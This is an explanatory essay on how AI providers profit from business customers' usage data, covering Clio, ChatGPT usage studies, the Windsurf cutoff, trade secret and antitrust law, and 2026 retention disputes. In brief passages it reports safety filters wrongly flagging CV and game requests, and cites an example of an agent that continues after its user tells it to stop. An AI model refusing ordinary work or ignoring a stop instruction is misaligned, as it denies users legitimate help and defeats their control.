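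Comparing the two versions would show whether the data helps, but not whether it gives a lead. To test for a lead, the company would also train versions on 1% and 10% of the data, and score common and rare tasks separately. If the version trained on 10% did almost as well as the one trained on all of it, a competitor with a tenth of Cursor's users could nearly match Cursor. If scores on rare tasks kept rising up to the full amount, the largest provider would have an advantage that smaller ones couldn't easily get. A version trained on six-month-old data would show how quickly the advantage fades. As in the test of chat feedback, a version trained on equally costly synthetic or expert tasks would show whether a competitor could buy the same improvement.

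The gain from user data should be measured as a length of time as well as a score. Suppose the data adds three points on a benchmark where competitors improve by 1.5 points a month, which puts the provider two months ahead. If new data adds another 1.5 points every month, the provider stays two months ahead for as long as its users stay. If the monthly gains shrink, competitors catch up, and if the gains grow with the number of users, the feedback loop works as its supporters describe.

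## What a provider learns without training on the data

A provider can profit from its users' sessions without improving its model. If it sees in its logs that thousands of people are drafting insurance decisions and that many of them give up halfway, it can build a claims product without changing the model's weights. A promise not to train on the data doesn't prevent this.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

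Users send AI companies millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read. Anthropic has its own models read a sample of them, using a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. Suppose that freelance adjusters ask Claude about storm claims from their personal accounts. Clio would handle their chats like this:

1. For each chat, the software records simple facts, such as the number of turns, and asks a model what task the user wanted done. The model might write "draft a decision on a hail damage claim".
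2. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then forms groups. It places a set of centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short description, such as "help adjusters decide storm damage claims".
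4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad ones.
5. Staff browse the result as a tree or a map, and can colour each group by its growth or by how often Claude refused the request.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Sorting 100,000 real conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost less than $500.

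In a million chats from individual accounts, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at more than 10%. Clio also found uses few people would have thought to look for. Users had Claude run their fantasy role-playing games, for example, and elder care came up unusually often in chats in Japanese.

Clio has four privacy safeguards. The models that summarise the chats and describe the groups have instructions to leave out private details. The software drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and another model deletes any group whose description still reveals private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

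Anthropic designed these safeguards to hide the identities of people and organisations, not to protect know-how. Clio's auditor scores privacy from 1 to 5, and text with only general information gets a 5. The claims handler's rule about one-sided hail would get a 5, although it is the sort of lesson Nadella thinks customers are losing. Clio's usual question, about the task, wouldn't reveal the rule, but staff choose the question and could ask what mistake the user corrected.

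When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the minimum group size and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single chat broke its rules. These searches also cover some business traffic sent directly through Anthropic's API, but not traffic from trusted customers with zero data retention.

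### How OpenAI counts messages

OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT messages into a fixed list of 24 categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that they adapted a classifier OpenAI's research teams already used to see which capabilities people were asking for. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. One tool removed personal details, and a language model then chose a category for the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. A message like "10 more" makes sense only if the model can see that the user has just asked for, say, things to do with teenagers.

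No researcher saw the text of any message. The study left out users on business plans, minors, deleted chats and everyone who had opted out of training. The team compared usage with people's jobs through a "clean room", in which an outside partner held the employment records and returned only results that covered at least 100 users.

The most useful findings for a product team concern change over time.

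| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

Total messages grew more than fivefold over the same period, so the number of writing messages still grew even as their share fell. Image requests jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI released a better image generator, and stayed well above their old level after the initial excitement. Seeking information looks like a close substitute for web search, so the table also shows where ChatGPT might be taking business from Google.

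Another classifier used the two messages that followed a given message to estimate whether the user was satisfied. Requests for information or advice scored better than requests to produce something, and users' own ratings showed the same pattern. A provider could learn from this where its product disappoints people, without any reward signal or training run.

OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly through a programme called Signals (OpenAI, 2026). Signals adds differential privacy, which makes small random changes to the statistics so that no one can trace them back to an individual. It covers only consumer use, so it doesn't show what OpenAI sees in business traffic.

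### From a usage chart to a product

Anthropic studies business traffic in aggregate, though the 2024 paper left it out of its published results. In September 2025, Anthropic examined for the first time how firms use its API. In January, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a standard set of questions about anonymised transcripts from both Claude.ai and the API, including how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. So Anthropic can still use a business customer's sessions to study how companies use AI, even if the customer's contract rules out training.

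Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives a more detailed picture, using a continuous sample instead of week-long ones. It shows that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on a typical day in May. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, while in Claude Code the user typically writes one prompt. Conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, which matters to a company that sells subscriptions at a fixed price.

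Here is how a product team might use such data, with invented figures.

| Task | Sessions per week | Monthly growth | Users who repeat the request or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating policy letters | 90,000 | 1% | 4% |
| Drafting claims decisions | 40,000 | 15% | 35% |
| Summarising medical reports | 12,000 | 20% | 10% |

Translation has the most users, but 14,000 claims sessions go badly each week, compared with 3,600 for translation and 1,200 for medical reports. Claims drafting is also growing fast, so it looks like the best opportunity for a new product. The table contains no customer names and none of the handler's reasoning. To build a good product, the team would still have to find out why the claims sessions failed, whether from corrections like the handler's, interviews with customers, or a retired adjuster.

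Providers have described several decisions they based on how people used their products. When Anthropic introduced Cowork in January 2026, it said people had begun using Claude Code for many jobs besides programming, so it built a version for non-programmers. In 2025 it had added weekly limits to its subscriptions after noticing that some customers ran Claude Code around the clock. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio showed Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, staff used Clio to refine their safety measures. OpenAI tests unreleased models by replaying old chats through them.

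These cases show that aggregate data has commercial value, though none required Anthropic or OpenAI to take one customer's secrets. Anthropic's own researchers, Tamkin and colleagues, acknowledge this value when they list competition among the reasons providers rarely release usage data, since rivals could learn about a provider's users from it.

### Why Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf sold a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, much like Cursor's, and recommended Claude to its users. Anthropic launched Claude Code, a competing product, in February 2025. That spring, news spread that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, it gave Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the coding tool Devin immediate direct access, but not Windsurf, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025).

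In early June, Anthropic also cut off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought from it for older Claude models. Windsurf complained that it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay, in a post now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It had to stop offering those models directly to free users, who could then use them only by paying Anthropic themselves.

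Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

The sale then fell through, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Google hired away some of Windsurf's staff, and in July Cognition bought what was left. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cognition promised Windsurf "full access to the latest Claude models". On 16 July, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had withheld from Windsurf when the model launched in May. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s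 model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) describes Anthropic and Windsurf as "friends again".

The sequence of events fits Kaplan's explanation better than a plan to remove Claude Code's competitors. Cursor and Copilot also competed with Claude Code, and both kept their access. Windsurf competed with it as much under Cognition as it had before, yet Anthropic gave Windsurf direct access to a newer model once OpenAI was no longer involved.

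The case contains no evidence that Anthropic used Windsurf's data. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may instead have feared that text generated by Claude would end up with OpenAI. The case does show how much a tool can depend on a supplier that sells a rival product. Windsurf had about $100 million in annual revenue that April, and within six weeks of losing its supply it belonged to another company. A provider can see from its accounts which markets are growing, and it can also decide which companies in those markets get its best model.

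### Stolen, seen or obvious

AI laboratories now compete with their customers in several markets. Claude Code and Codex compete with coding tools whose makers buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2026 Anthropic added plugins for legal and financial work to Cowork, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information services to lawyers, fell sharply. Moves like these have three possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

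| Explanation | What it predicts | What is known about coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| The provider used customers' private data | Its product copies details that only customers' sessions contained | Nobody has produced such a detail |
| The provider saw demand in its own traffic | It enters markets where its traffic is heavy, perhaps before outsiders notice them | Coding led Anthropic's usage figures two months before it launched Claude Code |
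| The market was obvious | Companies without access to those logs enter it too | GitHub had been selling Copilot since 2022, and Cursor and Windsurf had followed |

Obvious demand for coding tools is enough to explain why Anthropic built Claude Code. AI labs employ many programmers, and Anthropic has said that Claude Code began as a tool for its own staff. Anyone who read the technology press in 2024 knew that developers would pay for AI assistance. Anthropic was therefore likely to release a coding product under all three explanations, so the release is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

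Anthropic clearly saw the demand as well. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*, written for investors, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came through the API in March 2025, and that Claude was the default model in the coding tools Cursor, Windsurf and Bolt.new. Anthropic could see this demand from its invoices without using Clio, even for customers with zero data retention.

Such knowledge probably adds speed and confidence. An outsider has to wait for a startup to announce its revenue, while the supplier sees the startup's consumption every day. It could see that one customer's usage had tripled in a quarter, or that customers in a little-noticed field such as freight billing were spending heavily, before any journalist reported it. So the advantage should be greatest in markets that are less conspicuous than coding. Law and finance are not among them, since everyone knows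 that lawyers and bankers are expensive.

Anthropic publishes some of this knowledge. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) and earlier editions track which tasks people bring to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that, in the March edition, coding was still the largest use, at 35%, and was moving from the chat window to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Competitors can read these figures too, but they can't learn from them which of Anthropic's customers are growing.

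The private-data explanation has the least support, and even Dinneen and Vagle don't claim to know that it happens. Outsiders might not find evidence if it did, because product teams don't publish their reasons. But a provider has little need to risk breaking a contract when it can already identify the same markets from its invoices and the newspapers.

### Engineers inside the client's office

A provider may learn much more about a customer from a consulting project than from the customer's logs. AI labs now place their own staff with large clients, as Palantir did before them. These "forward deployed engineers" learn how the client works and build AI systems around its procedures. In 2026 OpenAI set up a subsidiary for this, the Deployment Company, with $4 billion of initial investment, and Anthropic was reportedly planning a $1.5 billion venture with several investment firms.

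Suppose such an engineer spends three months with the insurer. She needs a way to tell whether the new system works, so she asks the claims handlers for 200 old cases and the right decision in each. They disagree about some of them, and she gets them to write down why. By the end, the project has produced these by-products:

- 200 validated tasks, each with an agreed answer;
- a marking standard that explains what separates a good decision from a bad one;
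- records of how experts decided the difficult cases;
- a working copy of the insurer's claims software in which an agent can practise.

This is close to what Bridgewater made when its investors labelled documents. Such a project also avoids the sceptics' objection about tacit knowledge, because the engineer's job is to make that knowledge explicit by sitting beside the handlers and asking why they rejected a claim. OpenAI says specialists reviewed hundreds of real examples in its work with John Deere, which makes farm machinery.

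Laboratories buy similar material from outside suppliers, so it has a rough price. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people at suppliers and laboratories and reported in January 2026 that a single training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and a copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. At those rates, the insurer's 200 tasks would be worth $40,000 to $400,000, or $160,000 to $2 million with exclusive rights.

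These figures may overstate what the insurer's cases are worth to a laboratory. Suppliers build their tasks for training, with automatic marking, while the insurer's cases might need a lot of work before a laboratory could use them. But the price measures only what a laboratory would pay to get such tasks elsewhere, and the insurer could lose more than that if its marking standard helped forty competitors settle claims as well as it does.

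No public evidence shows that a laboratory has moved such material from a client's project into a general model or a competing product. Whether it may do so depends on the contract. Even if the files stay with the client, the engineer learns how insurers work, as any consultant does, and may advise the people who choose the laboratory's next product. Microsoft evidently thinks clients worry about this, because it promotes its own team of embedded engineers by promising that customers keep the results.

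### What Amazon did with its sellers' data

Amazon ran a marketplace for independent sellers while selling its own goods on the same site, so it could see its competitors' orders and revenue, which they couldn't see about one another. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2019 and later accused Amazon of using this non-public data in its retail business to help decide what to sell and at what price. The advantage came from seeing all the sellers' data together, more than from any one seller's data. The same would be true for an AI provider with forty insurers as customers.

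In December 2022 the Commission accepted Amazon's commitment to stop using such data in its competing retail business, whether through employees or automated tools. An independent trustee monitors whether Amazon complies. The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a similar rule for the largest platforms, but Dinneen and Vagle point out that the Commission left AI services off the Act's list of covered services. They also warn that companies often only partly fulfil such commitments and that enforcement is poor.

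The comparison with AI isn't exact. Amazon's data showed what customers bought and for how much, which is what a retailer needs to know to choose its stock. An AI provider sees requests and drafts, but often never learns whether the resulting product sold. However, an insurer's prompts may reveal how it runs its business, which a seller's sales figures don't. Timing matters too, since the Commission took more than three years to secure the commitment, while Windsurf lost its independence less than two months after Anthropic cut its supply.

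### Disclosure that would separate the explanations

Amazon's sellers could suspect that it was using their data, but only someone with access to its internal records could check, and the same is true of AI providers. For each product that competes with its customers, a provider could give an independent examiner the documents recording its decision to build the product and a log of who had looked at usage data beforehand and in how much detail. The demand explanation would be more plausible if the team had seen only a chart of broad categories, and Nadella's claim would be more plausible if team members had opened one customer's transcripts or a report on that customer's traffic.

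An examiner would also want to know whether product staff can see usage by named customer. A provider could separate the people who run accounts and abuse checks from those who plan products, and have someone outside the company test the separation. For embedded projects, it could give each client a list of the tasks, marking standards and expert records the work produced, noting every team that received copies of them.

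If providers disclosed how much API traffic came from each industry, outside researchers could look for signs that usage guides product launches without seeing anyone's secrets. Comparing traffic with later launches at a single company would prove little, because a model that is good at law attracts law firms and also makes a legal product easier to build. Comparing two laboratories with similar models would be more informative. Suppose one has many customers in freight billing and the other has almost none, but both can read the same press coverage of the industry. If laboratories repeatedly entered industries where they had more traffic than equally capable rivals, and those rivals stayed out, public information couldn't explain the difference.

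## Who owns what use produces

A provider can profit from its customers' sessions whether or not it trains on them, so the argument soon turns to who is entitled to the profit. People often take a side just by what they call the data.

### Waste, surplus or wages

Engineers used "data exhaust" to mean the records left over from running a website long before Nadella applied the word to AI. He insists that the exhaust is valuable, but the word suggests fumes that nobody owns and anyone may collect. A reasonable argument for that view is that the claims handler types a prompt because she wants a draft, so creating the record takes her no extra effort, while the provider pays to store it and to find the few useful lines among thousands.

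But a by-product can still have an owner. A sawmill cuts logs to make lumber, but it also owns the sawdust and can sell it to chipboard makers. The most valuable part of the record is hardly a by-product anyway. The handler could perhaps have fixed the bad draft herself in the time it took to explain about the gutters. A provider might answer that she explained to get a better second draft, and that she got one.

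In her 2015 article *Big Other*, Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, objected to the word "exhaust". She argued that people who think of data as waste are less likely to object when others take it and make money from it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes how Google at first used its search logs to improve search, which benefited the people searching, and later used them to predict which ads people would click. She uses the term "behavioral surplus" for the data a company takes beyond what it needs to improve its service.

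Zuboff's test depends on what the company does with the data. A provider that uses the edits developers reject to improve its coding assistant for them is doing what early Google did. A provider that uses an insurer's corrections to start handling claims itself is taking a surplus. But one training run can do both. The same new weights would write better drafts for the insurer, its competitors and the provider's own claims service, and nobody could say which part of the change was surplus. Zuboff was also writing about people who had little idea that anyone was watching them, whereas an insurer has lawyers to read the contract.

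Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues proposed in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that companies should pay people for the data they produce. They thought pay would also improve the data by giving people a reason to take care over it. But pay doesn't guarantee better data. Bridgewater paid outside firms for labels, and many were wrong.

One of these economists, Glen Weyl, had suggested with the lawyer Eric Posner in *Radical Markets* (2018) that a family of four might eventually earn more than $20,000 a year from its data, if AI became a large industry and paid labour its usual share. That is $5,000 a person, or about $1.65 trillion a year for 330 million Americans. The present market is far smaller. Tunguz, an investor in software companies, puts the combined revenue of startups that sell AI training data at roughly $10 billion. If the laboratories paid all of that to the 500 million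 people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, each would get $20 a year. Even that overstates the value of users' data, because most of the $10 billion pays for data that experts produced deliberately or that software generated.

An even split also hides large differences between users. In the earlier invented case, 1,000 drafts yield five lessons about claims in general. Five finished training tasks would sell for $1,000 to $10,000 at suppliers' usual prices, but a correction is only raw material for such a task. If it were worth a hundredth of the price, the insurer's lessons would be worth one to ten cents a draft. An insurer that processes a million drafts a year might reasonably ask for a discount of $10,000 to $100,000.

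An insurer bargaining alone probably wouldn't succeed. Removing one reaction from a million raises the error in an estimate by only about one part in two million, so the provider wouldn't notice the loss of any one contributor, though it would certainly notice if they all left. For this reason, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues wanted something like a union for people who supply data. Forty insurers bargaining together would have more to offer than one.

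The labour argument is awkward for Nadella, who speaks for companies. The insurer pays the handler a salary, and what she writes at work normally belongs to the insurer. But she spent twenty years acquiring her judgement. If the insurer follows his advice and trains a model on her corrections, she could complain, as the insurer does about the provider, that she is giving away the knowledge that makes her worth employing.

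There is also a case for letting the lessons spread, whoever owns them. Data is non-rival, so one person's use leaves as much for everybody else. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that companies that own data may hoard it for fear of being displaced, and that society does better when consumers own it and can sell it to many firms. If forty insurers stop paying for roofs that hail barely touched, premiums should fall. Keeping each company's know-how to itself would protect the best insurer at some cost to policyholders at every insurer.

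### Know-how that is hard to sue over

Lawyers have trouble classifying what a model learns. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes weights as neither expressive works, like books, nor discrete inventions, and copyright has long excluded anything functional. So nobody holds a copyright in the rule about one-sided hail once a model has learned it, and in practice the rule belongs to whoever holds the weights.

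Trade secret law is the insurer's most promising protection. According to Dinneen and Vagle, it covers information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

If the insurer keeps a marking standard for claims decisions, with 200 worked cases, on a restricted drive and shares it with a provider under a confidentiality clause, a court could well protect it. The handler's remark about hail is less likely to be protected, because competent adjusters elsewhere probably know it and a provider could learn it by hiring one. So the law best protects the kind of document that companies already guard, and does little for the remarks that Nadella worries about.

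The insurer can also lose its protection by accident, because information it shares with a provider that has no duty to keep it confidential may stop being a secret in law. If an employee pastes the marking standard into a personal account with training switched on, the provider's lawyers could argue that the standard is no longer secret.

Then the insurer has to say exactly what the secret is. "Something in our four million prompts" would not be specific enough. A company can protect a compilation of facts that are each public, but only if the compilation is valuable because it is secret. Dinneen and Vagle see most of the value in general knowledge, which fits this requirement poorly.

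A dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows how demanding the courts are. xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets by recruiting xAI staff. By the end, the claim rested on a recruiting presentation at which a former xAI engineer allegedly disclosed how the company had trained Grok 4. Judge Lin found that OpenAI's continued interest in the engineer could count against it only if OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that he had disclosed secrets, and she dismissed the claim. OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The insurer would have less trouble proving knowledge, since a provider can hardly deny that it received the prompts, but more trouble proving use, because its only evidence might be a later model that is good at hail claims.

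Even if the insurer wins, the company can't delete the lesson from its model as it would delete a file, because the lesson is spread across the model's weights. Each training step changes a huge number of weights slightly, and later steps change the same ones again. Retraining without the insurer's data would work but would be enormously expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but these are hard to check because a model might stop stating the hail rule when asked and still apply it to claims.

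Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a judge would order a company to delete an entire model, because the penalty would be far out of proportion to one customer's loss. They think royalties are more realistic. American regulators have gone further against small companies. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. That doesn't show regulators would demand the same for a frontier model that millions of businesses use.

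Contracts have a similar weakness. A provider that weighs only money will break its promise if it expects to gain more than it would pay in damages. Suppose a breach is worth $50 million to a provider, each of forty insurers could recover $3 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out. The expected damages are 0.1 × 40 × $3 million, or $12 million. Each insurer would have to be able to recover more than $12.5 million for damages alone to deter the provider. Dinneen and Vagle therefore suggest that legislators set damages for such breaches in advance. The example omits the customers a provider would lose after a scandal, and a company whose business depends on trust may fear that loss more than a lawsuit.

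### Why antitrust law arrives too early or too late

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, is about companies that shut out their rivals. It does little to restrict companies that demand tough terms from their customers, so it may not cover some of the harm that worries Nadella.

Dinneen and Vagle consider two moments at which the insurer might sue. The first is when a dominant provider tells it to permit training or lose access to the best model. Because the two companies don't compete at that point, an American court would probably treat this as the provider's right to choose its terms, unless the terms also kept out other AI companies, for instance by forbidding the insurer to use a competitor's model. The second is when the provider uses what it has learned to enter insurance. This adds a competitor to the market, which antitrust law normally encourages, so the insurer would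 have a case only if the provider came dangerously close to monopolising insurance.

The reasoning is more sensible than it sounds to the insurer. Policyholders gain if the provider handles claims faster and more cheaply, and American courts give more weight to their interests than to the insurer's. Dinneen and Vagle accept that the benefits might justify the damage to established firms, and they warn against regulating too early.

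Brookings (2026) reached the same view of American antitrust law while looking at a different danger, that an AI company will degrade or refuse service to customers whose products compete with its own. It suggests banning unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why Windsurf lost its supply of Claude while Cursor kept it, and it might have succeeded, since OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf but not Cursor. But the rule would not stop a provider from learning from its customers' data, as long as it served them all equally.

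European law is broader. A dominant company in the EU may not impose unfair trading conditions, so exploiting customers can be an offence in itself. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, applying German law, ruled against Facebook for requiring people to let it collect their data from other websites if they wanted to use the network. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2023 that a competition authority may take breaches of the GDPR into account in such a case. The insurer could make a similar complaint if a provider required it to allow training on its data as a condition of using the model. It would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which is difficult while several laboratories keep overtaking one another. By the time one of them was clearly dominant, it could have had years of its customers' data.

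Dinneen and Vagle's most modest proposal, and perhaps their most useful, is a safe harbour that would let companies show one another their data terms without fear of an antitrust case. Providers know which customers have negotiated strong protections, but the other customers don't, and laboratories have tended to offer better terms once such deals became known. Congress did something comparable in 1984 so that American chipmakers could do research together.

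### Thirty days of logs

Most large customers were unwilling to wait for legislators or courts, and in the summer of 2026 they argued with the laboratories about data storage. On 9 June Anthropic required customers using its new model, Claude Fable 5, to accept 30 days of data storage. Forrester pointed out that this overrode zero-retention agreements some businesses had already negotiated.

Anthropic's stated reason was the need to detect abuse that shows up only across many requests. Its later post, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, added that thieves had been using credentials stolen from business customers. The insurer also has an interest in catching this, because every request a thief sends under the insurer's login looks as if the insurer sent it.

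Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations stored under the rule. A small group of reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and they can't alter the log of what they opened. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days. It could keep flagged inputs for up to two years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

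OpenAI accepted that premise on 19 August, when it restated its zero-retention offer and previewed Private Safety Processing, which monitors records that customers keep themselves. It added the example of an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop. But it argued that customers need predictable terms and have their own duties to the people whose medical and financial records they hold. It was also developing an option to store the monitored records itself, under encryption keys that the customer controls.

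Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in early September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The customers had told it that if another company held their data, they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Some are also bound by rules on who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's staff could not review them. Under the new arrangement, customers keep the records and their own staff handle the alerts.

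The public beta began in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two companies' positions are now close.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage by default | At least 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models | Up to 30 days, to detect abuse |
| Zero retention | Temporarily, on Fable models, for eligible customers | With OpenAI's approval |
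| Monitoring across requests | On records in the customer's cloud account | On records in the customer's storage |
| Who gets the alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| What the provider reserves | It may change or withdraw the temporary arrangement | It may make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, with written notice |

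The last row matters to anyone who moved to OpenAI in August for its firmer promise. OpenAI reserves the right to keep such a customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems. Its staff may not read these logs unless the law requires it, but OpenAI may also let them review content that its classifiers flag if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Zero retention also doesn't cover every feature. An insurer that uploads files, trains a custom model or runs its private tests with OpenAI's own tools has to let OpenAI store the material. Nadella wants companies to keep these same activities inside their boundary.

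In both systems the provider's software still reads the text. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the records to train models or classifiers, which closes one gap in the wording of its contracts. The customer controls the audit log, so it can see when the software opened a record but not what the software inferred from it. Storing the records in the customer's account makes secret training harder but doesn't rule it out, because the kind of continual learning that Dinneen and Vagle describe wouldn't need a stored copy.

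They had cited the June rule as a sign that a provider with an unmatched model can dictate terms. Later events count somewhat against that view. Within three months a competitor had offered something better, and Anthropic had changed its design and promised eligible customers zero retention in the meantime, though it still chose who was eligible.

### Companies that held back

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its staff's use of Fable 5 within a day, while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Kanchwala, the block applied to the Copilot that Microsoft's staff use, and they could still use Claude models with zero retention.

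In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that other large firms had cut back their use of an Anthropic model or demanded new guarantees. These details come from 李's Chinese-language retelling, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*.

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Used Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for monitoring its supply chain |
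| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable to its customers and demanded zero retention that Anthropic could never revoke |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm | Barred staff from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software |
| A large American utility | Dropped a test of Fable on core power systems when Anthropic refused an irrevocable promise, but kept using Anthropic's products for finance and personnel |
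| Novo Nordisk, a drug maker | Let Claude handle public and general material, but no proprietary data |

Palantir was selling "AI sovereignty" at the time, so its stand was also good advertising. The other firms mostly kept their supplier and sorted their work by how sensitive it was. If many customers do this, the laboratories will still see plenty of routine letters and public code, but a strong model has little left to learn from those. They will see fewer of the difficult cases in which an expert corrects the model. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that sending a company's intellectual property to somebody who might be trying to replace that company is "very uncomfortable". He also said he wasn't scared of Anthropic and loved Fable 5.

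In the same report, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including a recent one that it used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI had said it collected metadata to understand how people use its services. Both statements can be true, but together they mean that OpenAI could keep a promise about prompts and outputs and still use data from business customers to improve its models. Customers in the report worried that supposedly de-identified data might still record how their employees work, and they couldn't find out where the limits were.

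### What protection costs

The available protections stop different ones of the four uses that a provider can make of a session.

| Protection | Stops training? | Stops test-building? | Stops use in product decisions? | Stops monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard business terms | Yes, by promise | Depends on the wording | No | No |
| Negotiated terms | Yes, by promise | Yes, if the contract lists it | Yes, if the contract lists it | Rarely |
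| Zero retention | Yes, because no text remains | Yes | Only partly, because usage counts remain | No |
| Storage in the customer's account | Yes, by promise and by limiting access | Yes, in the same way | Only partly | No, but the customer handles the alerts |
| Switching between providers | No | No | No | No |
| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the company has to do it instead |

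Negotiating terms takes lawyers' time and bargaining power. Even Palantir failed to get an irrevocable promise covering every Anthropic model. Zero retention costs little, but it requires the provider's approval and makes some features unavailable. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it would still know if something in the insurer's traffic had looked suspicious.

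Anthropic charges nothing for its new safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud company to store the records. If the insurer makes 1,000 drafts a day and each takes up 50 kilobytes with its background documents, 30 days of records come to 1.5 gigabytes of text, which Amazon would store for about three cents a month. The insurer's main expense is staff who can tell a stolen login from a colleague working late.

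Switching between providers gives a company bargaining power but hardly any secrecy. Suppose the insurer divides its drafts equally among three providers. Each sees a third of the corrections, so its error in estimating how often a certain kind of draft fails is about 1.7 (√3) times as large as a single provider's would be. For a common kind of draft, that makes no practical difference. The insurer now relies on promises from three providers instead of one, and each knows roughly as much as the one provider did before.

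A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines stops all four uses. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman has long run such models on servers with no internet connection. "You're trading control for responsibility", Rob Gregory of the security adviser Optiv told Forlini, because the company needs people who can run the model and may have to accept a weaker one. Microsoft offers to take on part of the work, and has pitched at least one large OpenAI customer an AI system that runs entirely on private servers, for millions of dollars over several years.

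Whether the insurer saves money by running its own model depends mostly on volume. Suppose, with invented figures, that machines and engineers would cost it $600,000 a year and that a hosted model costs 60 cents a draft. The insurer would break even at a million drafts a year. If its own model also gets two more drafts wrong in every hundred, and each mistake takes $20 of a handler's time to fix, the saving per draft falls from 60 cents to 20 and the insurer needs three million drafts. Semafor reports that open models are rapidly closing this gap in quality.

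Forty smaller insurers could jointly run one model for $15,000 each, and no AI laboratory would see their claims. But if they trained it on everyone's corrections, the insurer whose handler knows about one-sided hail would again be passing that knowledge to its competitors.
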